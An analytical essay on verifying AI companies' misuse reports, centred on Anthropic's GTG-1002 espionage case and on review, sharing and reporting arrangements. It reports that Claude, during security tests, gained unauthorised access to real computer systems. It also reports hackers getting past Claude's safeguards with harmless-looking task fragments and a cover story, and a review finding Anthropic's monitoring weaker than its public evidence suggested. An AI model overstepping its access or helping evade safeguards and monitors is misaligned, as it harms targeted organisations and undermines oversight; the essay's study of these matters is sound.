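| Why China? | No grounds | Infrastructure, behaviour, targets, office hours, a Chinese holiday, undisclosed evidence | The network that hid the hackers' location, targets, lunch breaks, national holidays |
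| Who received indicators? | Not stated | Partners with information-sharing agreements | Partners, including other AI labs |
| How many break-ins? | "A handful" | Up to four | "A handful" |
| How much did Claude do? | 80 to 90 percent | Work that would have taken about 10 people | The same, as a "preliminary estimate" |

Critics often combined separate complaints. One security consultant, quoted by The Stack, objected in a single sentence that Anthropic had given defenders neither an indicator nor a hint about attribution. But an indicator such as a server address could help a defender without showing who was behind the attack, and neither an indicator nor an attribution would show how much of the work Claude had done.

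### Could defenders search for the hackers?

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. He said it had no indicators and the techniques were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that, as a result, an organisation attacked by the same hackers from the same computers had no way to discover that it was a victim.

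Beaumont's two points are slightly in tension. If security products already detected the hackers' tools, file hashes for those tools would have added little. The addresses of the hackers' servers, which Anthropic also left out, would have been more useful. Anthropic wrote that the hackers ran commands on dedicated machines and used a callback system, in which a target's computer contacts the attacker's server to confirm that an exploit works. Both would probably have left addresses in victims' logs.

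Publishing the addresses of the hackers' servers would have revealed little about how Anthropic finds accounts. The hackers had known since September that Anthropic had banned them, and they could assume it had read their requests. They had also had about two months to replace the servers. Organisations could still have searched their logs for the old addresses. This mattered because Anthropic had evidence that the hackers had passed their access to other teams, who could still have been inside a victim's network in November.

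The addresses the hackers used to connect to Claude were more sensitive. According to Graham, they used a private obfuscation network, a set of machines that hides where traffic comes from. If other Chinese groups relied on the same network, publishing its addresses would have warned all of them, and Anthropic might have lost a way to find their accounts. But Anthropic could have withheld these addresses and still published the ones used to attack victims, unless the hackers used the same machines for both.

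In reply, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it, but had not wanted to share them with the general public. His published remarks don't explain why, and he didn't claim that publication would have exposed a detection signal. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information.

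Private sharing reaches large companies, and the notifications reached at least some of the targets Anthropic knew about. Neither helps an organisation that the hackers attacked without using Claude, since Anthropic could not see those attacks.

Critics also contrasted Anthropic with Volexity, a security company that had published indicators a month earlier for a suspected Chinese group. Volexity believed the group used language models, partly because of the group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns. The comparison is a little unfair because Volexity presumably saw the attacks from the victims' side, so its indicators could not expose an AI company's detection methods. Before publishing indicators, Anthropic would have had to separate that kind of evidence from evidence that could expose its own methods.

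### Was it China?

The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article, noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers. Klein and Graham later described several clues. The value of each clue depends on how much more likely that clue would be if the Chinese state were responsible than if someone else were.

The hackers' infrastructure could be the strongest clue that the Chinese state was involved. Klein said it overlapped with that of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and Graham said the hackers controlled the obfuscation network themselves. If only Chinese state hackers had ever used that network, its use here would be hard to explain any other way, but the clue would be much weaker if the network's owners rented it out. Anthropic did not say which earlier groups it meant or who had attributed them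 to China, so outsiders can't tell which is the case.

Klein also mentioned overlaps in behaviour, but these are hard to assess because the hackers relied on tools that many groups use. AI may weaken this kind of evidence further. In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) discusses a Chinese group that used AI to expand its collection of malware, and warns that grouping hackers by their behaviour may become much harder.

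Klein said the targets matched the probable goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The published categories don't show this, since technology companies, banks, chemical makers and governments would interest almost any spy agency. The targets' countries might have been better evidence. Anthropic could have published a count of targets by country and sector without naming victims, and the hackers would have learned nothing from it, because they already knew whom they had attacked.

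The usage logs showed that the hackers worked from roughly nine to six, took lunch breaks and stopped at weekends. The framework could run for hours unattended, so this pattern presumably reflects when people were present to approve the next step. It fits an office in China, but also one in Singapore, Taiwan or Western Australia, which share China's time zone.

A Chinese holiday would narrow this down, but neither Klein nor Graham named one. China's National Day is October 1, days after the period in which Anthropic says it was banning the accounts. The logs may cover a longer period, or the clue may refer to another date. Anthropic could have settled this by naming the holiday.

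The office hours, lunch breaks and holidays should also count largely as one clue, because ordinary employees in a Chinese office would have all three. They suggest where the hackers worked but not who paid them, since a private contractor keeps similar hours to a ministry.

By describing these habits, Klein and Graham also told the hackers what to change. A careful group could approve steps at odd hours or leave the framework running over a holiday. Anthropic left this possible signal out of the report, where it would have helped readers judge the attribution, and then disclosed it in interviews and testimony.

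Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence pointing to China. The undisclosed evidence may be decisive, but outsiders can rely on it only as far as they trust Anthropic.

Some observers doubted the attribution because of the hackers' choice of model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought Chinese state hackers would prefer a private model to an American one whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they had wanted attention, to show Washington what they could do. That fits poorly with their efforts to hide, which included the obfuscation network, many separate accounts and a cover story for Claude. Graham had a simpler explanation, that the hackers used an American model because it was the best available. Anthropic and OpenAI have since described other operators, including Chinese ones, who also used American models despite the risk of being caught.

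Anthropic's description of the group's link to the state also changed between documents. In November, Anthropic called the group "state-sponsored". In his written testimony, Graham described it as sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party in some passages and "affiliated" with the party in another. None of the published clues distinguishes sponsorship from affiliation.

Anthropic could have let others check the attribution by naming the earlier groups, citing any public research on their infrastructure, and publishing the hackers' activity by hour and date. Naming the groups would probably have done little harm, but publishing details of the network might have made a working detection signal useless.

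### How much of the work did Claude do?

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted more detail. She wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had invented results, how often people had intervened, or how reliable the output was. She suggested that prompts, code samples and examples of failure would help defenders prepare.

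Anthropic had partly answered one of these questions in its blog post, where it estimated that people made decisions at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The full report describes operators starting a campaign by entering a target, which suggests that the figure applies to each target. With about 30 targets, people could have made more than a hundred decisions in total, although many attacks probably ended early.

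The figure of 80 to 90 percent is harder to interpret. Anthropic applied it to "all tactical work" in the report and to the whole campaign in the blog post, while Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks in his written testimony. Anthropic based it on the pace of activity, the number of requests and other patterns, but did not publish the calculation.

The report's two worked examples show how much the definition matters. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, which involved copying a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. If the low ends of these ranges go together, and the high ends do too, people contributed about 3 to 5 percent of the working time. If we count the listed steps, people did 2 of 16 in the first example and 2 of 11 in the second, or about 13 and 18 percent. The second method fits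 Anthropic's estimate better, but it gives approving a break-in the same weight as downloading a file.

Neither method includes the work of building the framework. Klein said this was the hardest part of the system and had taken intensive human work. He also told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic". A reader who saw only the percentage could easily have missed the human work involved.

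Anthropic also misstated the speed of the attack. It originally wrote in its blog post that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak. The next day, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing, but much less remarkable.

Other critics doubted that Claude could have done this. Dan Tentler, a security specialist quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), refused to believe that attackers could get results from AI models that nobody else could. At the December hearing, Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter, cited new Stanford research in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. This research makes Anthropic's account more plausible, though it can't show what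 Claude did for GTG-1002.

Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. Four break-ins among 30 targets would be a success rate of about 13 percent, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how well human hackers would have done against the same targets. If one operator could attack many organisations at once, the attacks might still be a good use of that person's time despite the low success rate.

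Anthropic could have answered most of Easterly's questions by publishing how many steps Claude attempted, how many worked, how often Claude invented a result and how often a person stepped in. These totals would have revealed almost nothing about how Anthropic detected the misuse.

Prompts and code are riskier to publish, mainly because other attackers could learn from them how to get past Claude's safeguards. Exact request rates might also help attackers slow down enough to avoid detection.

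### Congress, Beijing and the missing witnesses

The House Committee on Homeland Security invited Anthropic to testify because of the report. Its announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "partially autonomous". At the hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen went further, saying that attackers could now run complex campaigns with "little to no human interaction".

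Graham revealed more about detection there than Anthropic had in its report. He said Anthropic's systems included classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which are patterns that security teams use to recognise malware, and that one of these systems had led staff to investigate. He did not say which one or what it had matched. The disclosure was probably safe, because hackers already expect such systems and still don't know what exposed them.

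Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham replied that the hackers had hidden their connections, divided the attack into harmless-looking pieces and used a cover story. He also told the committee that they had used no fundamentally new techniques, which supported Beaumont's view of the attack.

Anthropic's silence about the victims let other people fill in the details. Magaziner described the campaign as an attack "against our country", and Representative Andy Ogles called it an attempt to undermine the United States. Graham's written statement referred to "foreign governments and global companies". Anthropic had told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers had not succeeded against the US government, but would not say whether they had tried.

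The error about speed also persisted after it was corrected. Lee, an executive at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, repeated the figure of thousands of requests per second in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an account of the hearing. The account also described all the targets as American and put the number of human interventions in the entire campaign at four to six.

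These details mattered because people were using the case to argue about policy. Graham called for restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, and Magaziner cited the attack as a reason to stop a planned sale of those chips. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had already accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta competed with Anthropic.

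The Chinese government rejected the accusation. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and said China opposed hacking. China's embassy in Washington added that tracing cyberattacks is complex. Like North Korea's denial over Sony, these responses reveal little about who was responsible. But Anthropic had published no evidence for the attribution by then, so Lin could complain about the lack of evidence without having to rebut any.

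By late 2026, no victim, government agency or other company appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign from its own records. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in the ATT&CK database, calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's description. The accompanying list of techniques, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, cites Anthropic's report, so it is not independent support.

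The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against Anthropic, because hacked companies often prefer to stay quiet and agencies may have their own secrets to protect. But agencies sometimes comment publicly. In their September 2026 advisory on the copying of American models, US agencies wrote that Chinese developers had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to La Nación (2026). They do not seem to have made a similar statement about GTG-1002.

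Anthropic has stood by the case. In written answers after the hearing, Graham cited it as proof that hackers were already probing the most capable models. The group received the maximum risk score in Anthropic's study of banned accounts, but that score is also based on the company's own records. Unlike the November report, Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for many cases.

### Which criticisms hold up?

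Beaumont was right that Anthropic should have given defenders something to search for. The attack servers' addresses would have been useful to organisations Anthropic hadn't contacted privately, and it gave no public reason for withholding all of them. The harm was probably limited, because Anthropic had notified affected organisations and shared indicators with partners. It had a better case for withholding details of the obfuscation network, because those details might have helped it find other accounts.

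The most serious criticism concerns the attribution. The public clues make it likely that the hackers worked in China, but they are much weaker evidence that the state sponsored them. Anthropic may well have had good evidence of state sponsorship, and some of it may have been too sensitive to publish. But it gave reporters several of its reasons within days, so it could have included them in the report, along with a confidence level and an acknowledgment that it was withholding other evidence.

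Easterly's criticism is the one Anthropic could have answered most easily. Anthropic's account of Claude doing most of the hands-on work under human supervision is believable, and the hackers' failures make it more credible. But Anthropic gave a precise-sounding estimate of 80 to 90 percent without publishing its method. It could have explained what it counted and how often Claude failed without revealing a signal it uses to detect misuse.

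## Can a claim be checked without publishing the signals behind it?

Anthropic shared indicators from the GTG-1002 case privately, so some of its partners probably know more about that campaign than the public does, but none appears to have said publicly what it found. Eichensehr's standard is to give enough evidence for others to corroborate an accusation. A company may be unable to do that without losing a signal, but it can still show the evidence to someone privately. How much that should reassure everyone else depends on who sees the evidence, what they are shown, and whether they are free to report it.

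Whether a claim can be checked without the signals behind it also depends on what a reader doubts. Some readers doubt that the activity happened at all. Others accept that it happened but think the company blamed the wrong people or overstated how much of the work the AI model did.

### Different details for different readers

The simplest arrangement is tiered release, in which the public gets some of the evidence and selected partners get more. Anthropic used it in 2026 against a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, a fraud case with no alleged link to a government. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but over two weeks in April Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which had talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million of the messages. The studio also recruited people to make video calls and follow users on social media, so that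 suspicious users would find a real person.

Anthropic published the domains it believed the studio controlled, the IP address of a proxy that carried the studio's requests, the address of its main server, two app identifiers and a list of brand names. It told Apple and Google which publishers were behind the store listings and how the apps had got through review. It also told other AI companies how the studio had used their models, one of which suggested replies for the human workers to send.

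Only Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores or search every submitted app for the same hidden code, so they had the most use for those details. The public report still described the trick in general terms. Part of each app's interface switched on only while the store was reviewing the app, and the studio varied the names in its code so that automated checks wouldn't connect the apps. This description lets readers understand the fraud without showing the studio exactly which traces Apple and Google are now looking for.

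An outsider can look up who registered the domains and test whether apps with different names contact the same servers. These checks could confirm that one operator ran several apps, but not the number of personas or Claude's share of the messages, because the evidence for both is in Anthropic's records. Apple and Google could check the review trick, but they have no duty to publish what they find. The apps' removal from the stores would only weakly support Anthropic's account, since stores remove apps for many reasons.

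Security teams usually label the information they share to show how far the recipient may pass it on. The most common system is the Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Red information is for the individual recipients only. Amber information may go to others in the recipient's organisation, and to its clients, if they need to know. Green information may circulate in the security community but not in public. Clear information may go anywhere. The labels depend on trust and have no legal force of their own.

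Tiered release fails if a recipient leaks. It also doesn't help anyone who has no agreement with the company, such as a small charity that the same hackers attacked. And it does little for a sceptic, who can't tell whether the private tier contains decisive evidence or just a longer list of addresses. A company could easily reduce this last problem by listing the kinds of evidence it shared privately and the kinds of organisation that received them, as Anthropic did in the dating-app case.

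### Sharing between AI companies

An AI company that receives a tip from a competitor can search its own records, which helps it stop misuse of its services and may let it check the accusation. In its weapons cases, Anthropic told other companies when it found that an operator was also using their services. One company's records may not be enough, as the dating-app case shows. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges to users. A company that supplied only the profile pictures would have had even less reason to be suspicious.

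But a second company may confirm that an operation exists without confirming who is behind it. Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI that a group of users connects through a certain proxy and works for a foreign ministry. OpenAI searches for the proxy and finds five accounts writing similar propaganda. It has now confirmed the activity and can measure how much of the work its own model did. It has confirmed the link to the ministry only if the accounts contain separate evidence of it, such as a ministry document. Microsoft's report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks usefully supported Anthropic's because it gave reasons from Microsoft's own investigation.

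In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Such an agreement sets out who may receive what information, but it can't determine whether the sharing is lawful. Competitors that exchange information about customers have to consider both privacy and antitrust law.

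The main US protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government for a cybersecurity purpose. It also protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules and exempts such exchanges from antitrust law. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

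The Act fits some threat reports much better than others. It defines a cybersecurity threat as something that may harm the security of an information system or the data on it. The addresses of the servers that GTG-1002 attacked from would qualify. A list of accounts that wrote fake grassroots posts probably would not, because posting them didn't involve breaking into a system, and the Act expressly excludes conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service. Many influence operations break an AI company's rules without attacking a computer, so companies can't rely on the Act when they share evidence about them.

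Companies also can't count on the Act lasting. Congress wrote it to expire on September 30, 2025, and it lapsed that autumn during a government shutdown. Congress then revived it for short periods, and the extension passed in early 2026 ran only until September 30 of that year. The Act protects sharing after that date only if a further extension covers it. Companies may share without the Act, but their lawyers have more reason to object, which can delay a warning for days.

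### Giving the data to outside researchers

Social media companies have tried letting independent researchers examine the evidence. In October 2018 Twitter published more than 10 million tweets from accounts it had linked to Iran and to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a propaganda company in St Petersburg. It kept publishing such collections for several years. It disguised the names of smaller accounts to protect any users it had included by mistake, and it did not publish the login data behind its attributions.

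Researchers who had the tweets could check what the accounts had posted, whether they posted the same links at the same times, and how many people had responded. In August 2022 Graphika, a company that studies social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory used data from Twitter and Facebook's owner, Meta, to describe a covert campaign that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. They found that most of its posts had received no more than a handful of likes or shares. They did not work out who was behind the campaign, and the attribution came from the companies. Twitter had given the presumed countries of origin as the United States and Britain, and in November Meta linked the campaign to people associated with the US military.

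This division was typical. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and a European counterpart, reviewed 59 reports by 24 organisations.

| What the report did about attribution | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Made its own | 19 |
| Cited someone else's | 26 |
| Added its own evidence to someone else's | 10 |
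| Made none | 4 |

Of the 59 reports, 36 started from an attribution made by someone else. Pamment and Smith call most of these attributions "inherited". Data held by Twitter was a source in 66 percent of the reports and data held by Facebook in 59 percent, but the companies did not give independent researchers the underlying technical data. A platform reaches a conclusion from its private records, tells a research team about the coming takedown, and points it towards public examples. The team then tries, not always successfully, to reach the same conclusion from different evidence.

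The platforms also chose the researchers. Graphika, Stanford and the Atlantic Council, a think tank, wrote half of the reports in the sample, and all three had data-sharing relationships with platforms. Advance notice let them publish on the day of a takedown. Pamment and Smith argue that researchers in this position are unlikely to contradict the company that gives them access, while other researchers can seldom study the accounts once the platform has deleted them. An outside report can therefore look like independent confirmation when it mostly adds examples to the platform's own account.

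That criticism may be a little unfair in the case of the campaign that promoted American interests, where researchers with privileged access published findings that embarrassed their own government. But they did not contradict Twitter or Meta. A better test would be whether a team with such access keeps it after publicly rejecting a platform's attribution.

Companies gave much of this access voluntarily, and some later withdrew it. In 2022 Twitter began moving from publishing data collections to sharing data with a group of vetted researchers. Elon Musk bought the company that October, many of the staff responsible left, and the releases stopped. Stanford wound down its observatory's work in 2024 after its researchers were accused, in lawsuits and congressional investigations, of helping to censor Americans. That August Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to follow public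 posts. The European Union has since made some access a legal right. Under its Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can request data from very large platforms and search engines to study certain risks, but the law doesn't require companies to hand over the evidence behind each attribution.

Companies have given researchers several reasons for withholding data, including privacy, commercial secrets and the danger of teaching operators how to avoid detection. Pamment and Smith accept that some of these reasons are good, but they suspect companies of exaggerating the limits of privacy law when it suits them, since the EU's data protection law has significant exemptions for research. They also point out that releasing data piecemeal lets a platform present each operation as an isolated case, which protects its business.

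An AI company would find it harder to publish its data than Twitter did, because tweets were already public and conversations with Claude or ChatGPT are private. The company could more easily give researchers only the text that an operator later posted publicly, along with the date its model wrote it. A date earlier than the public post would support the claim that the model had contributed, without revealing anything about how the company found the account.

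Pamment and Smith ask companies to explain their methods and state, at least roughly, how each kind of source contributed to the confidence level. They don't expect companies to release their most sensitive technical data. An AI company could write, for example, that its high confidence rests mainly on account records and would be only moderate without them. Outsiders still couldn't check the records, but they would know how much of the case they were taking on trust.

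### A body that can keep secrets

Nuclear inspectors have more experience than social media researchers in receiving evidence they can't publish. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are using nuclear material for weapons. It can inspect buildings but needs to know which ones. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) explains that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of a secret programme, while inspectors have the legitimacy to enter a site and confirm or disprove the suspicion because governments see them as impartial.

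A state that shares intelligence with the IAEA risks losing the source if the agency can't keep the material secret. Carnegie and Carson tested whether states share more when the agency protects intelligence better. They assembled new data on the intelligence states had disclosed to the agency and analysed the full set of known proliferation cases. They found that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

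In the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors took samples in North Korea whose chemistry contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced. The United States then gave the agency satellite photographs that pointed to two hidden waste sites, and in February 1993 the agency showed them to its governing board in a closed session. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit the sites. Because the agency also had its own samples, a government that distrusted the United States still had a reason to believe the accusation.

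Carnegie and Carson's finding fits their explanation, but other changes at the time could also account for it. After discovering how much of Iraq's weapons programme it had missed, the IAEA gained new inspection techniques and powers in the 1990s, which could have discouraged states from building secret facilities. A fall in suspected facilities might also mean that states had become better at hiding them. And researchers can count only the sharing that has since become public. Carnegie's *Replication Data for The Disclosure Dilemma* lists files from the CIA's public reading room among the sources. If more of the recent sharing is still secret, the true increase was larger than the measured one.

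Better protection did not end the worry. The Washington Institute's *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2009) proposed a full intelligence office at the IAEA and predicted that intelligence officials would be concerned about their sources and methods. In 2012 the Associated Press published a leaked document with calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield and said it suggested that Iran was working on a bomb. An article in Foreign Policy (2012) objected that too little was known about the document to support that claim. The article appeared while the IAEA was debating its growing use of outside information, and a leak of doubtful material could harm the agency's credibility as well as a source.

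Carnegie and Carson point out two further drawbacks. Keeping evidence secret conflicts with the aim of making international affairs more transparent, and states that have intelligence gain quiet influence over the body that receives it. A similar body for AI misuse would depend on the evidence companies chose to send. If OpenAI and Anthropic supplied most of it, the body would spend most of its time on operators that those two companies wanted to expose.

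An AI misuse body would also lack the IAEA's greatest advantage, which is that its inspectors can ask to visit a suspected site and take samples. The body could examine a company's logs and compare them with another company's, but it couldn't enter a ministry in Beijing or Abu Dhabi to find out who had been using the model. It might confirm that the activity occurred and that the company had reasoned carefully, but still be unable to establish who gave the orders.

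### A reviewer with confidential access

A company can also invite one outside organisation to examine its private evidence. Anthropic has done this with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR reviewed claims about the safety of Anthropic's models, not claims about who was behind misuse, so the example shows only how a review of an attribution might work.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), the reviewers read an unredacted report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions. Reviewers with this access can tell the public whether the missing passages change the argument, even if they can't disclose them.

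METR's October review showed that material left out of a public report can matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' wishes. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because its safeguards were good. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

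For that review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. They state that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed, which is reassuring about this review. But if a company blocks a review, people reading its public record can't know that the review took place.

Anthropic has since loosened the terms. On October 15 it announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

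Greater access did not mean that the public saw more evidence. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped competing developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another reviewer might therefore have reached a different conclusion, and the public cannot judge between them.

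METR exercised independent judgment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

A company may also find its own mistakes while preparing for an outside review. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, before METR had found anything wrong, Anthropic staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned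 about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

A review of an attribution could follow the same pattern. For GTG-1002, a reviewer could have compared the hackers' network with those of earlier Chinese groups, checked which holiday they took off, and recalculated the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The reviewer could then have published a confidence level and explained any disagreement with Anthropic. The reviewer would have to know how state-linked hackers operate, which is a different subject from model safety. It would also need permission to read customers' conversations, so another organisation would be intruding on their privacy.

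The reviewer would still see only what the company had collected. If an operator had planted a false letterhead, it would be in the files the reviewer read. If the company chose which case to submit, it would presumably choose a strong one. A review is better evidence about a company's reports in general if the reviewer picks the cases at random.

Reviewers who receive a case file months later also need to know that it is the one the company had when it made the accusation. The company could publish a cryptographic hash of the full file on the day of the report. The hash doesn't disclose the contents, but anyone who later receives the file can use it to confirm that nobody has added or changed evidence since then, though not that the original evidence was right.

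### Confirmation by a government

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and did not describe the methods, since an attacker could have used either. The companies had told the US government first. The companies' word alone gave the public no evidence for an extraordinary claim about their own products.

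The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US government, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency agreed with the companies that there was no immediate threat. It has its own cryptographers and a reputation to lose, so its confirmation makes the companies' claim considerably more credible. Outsiders learned that the weaknesses were real without being shown how to exploit them.

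Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because a competent cryptographer who receives the complete argument can check each step without trusting the sender. An attribution, however, depends on records such as logins, payments and messages. If a company gave the British agency its logs of GTG-1002, the agency could check whether they supported the conclusion, but it would have to trust that they were complete. It could test their completeness only by comparing them with material it had collected itself, such as intercepted messages from the same group.

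A government that has such intelligence must also protect its sources and methods, so it may be able to say only that it agrees with the company. The public then has a second conclusion but still no evidence, and that conclusion adds little if the government based it on the company's briefing. A confirmation is therefore more useful if the government says whether it had evidence of its own, which it can usually do without describing that evidence.

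A government's interests may also affect which accusations it endorses. The US government may endorse an accusation against China more readily than one against an ally. An American company that accused officials of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner, might wait a long time for official support, and readers could infer little from that silence about whether the company was right.

### Legal duties to report privately

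Tiered release, research access and outside review are mostly voluntary, so a company can abandon them when they become inconvenient. A law can require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, even if they tell the public nothing. Three such laws apply to large AI developers or soon will, but they cover little of what appears in threat reports.

| Law | In force? | What a developer must report | Deadline |
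|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Since January 1, 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Duty since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | "Serious incidents", to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

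California's definition of a critical safety incident covers some thefts of a model's weights and some losses of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts as such a risk only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

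GTG-1002 happened before the law took effect. It would probably have fallen outside the definition anyway, because people approved the break-ins and nobody has alleged damage on that scale. Fake news sites and dossiers on dissidents fit the definition even less. A company could publish a 140-page report on state-linked misuse without having been required to report any of it to California.

The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious damage to health or property, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category might include a model helping a foreign state track dissidents in Europe. But the Act's drafters were mainly thinking of harm caused by an AI system, and it isn't clear how far the reporting duty extends to a covert customer who writes propaganda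 by using the system as intended.

The laws keep the reports confidential. California exempts them from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services is to publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. EU authorities must keep trade secrets and other confidential information private. A company can therefore describe a detection signal to the authorities with less risk than in a public report, although a government database of such signals would be an attractive target for the states that appear in it.

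A report to the authorities creates a dated account that the company can't easily revise, so investigators can compare it with what the company later tells the public. The report alone doesn't verify the company's claim, because an official may file it without asking any questions. Some failures to report carry a penalty, which in California can reach $1 million for a large developer. There will usually be no such report for an ordinary influence operation.

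### Which arrangement answers which doubt?

The entries below assume that each arrangement works as intended. No international body yet does for AI misuse what the IAEA does for nuclear material, so the row for such a body is extrapolated from nuclear inspections.

| Arrangement | Did it happen? | Who did it? | How much did the model contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Yes, for partners who can match the indicators with their own records | Rarely | No |
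| Sharing between AI companies | Yes, if the operator used both companies' models | Only if the second company has separate evidence | Each company can measure its own model's share |
| Data for outside researchers | Yes, for public posts | Usually inherited from the company | Partly, if the company shows which posts its model wrote and when |
| A body that keeps secrets | Yes, from the records of several companies | Partly, without access to the suspect | Yes, if companies share full logs |
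| A reviewer with confidential access | Yes, if the company's records are complete | The reviewer can test the reasoning but may lack outside evidence | Yes; this is the reviewer's greatest advantage |
| Confirmation by a government | Yes, if it has evidence of its own | Yes, and often better than anyone else can | Rarely, without the company's logs |
| A legal duty to report | Only if officials investigate | Only if officials investigate | Only if the law requires those details |
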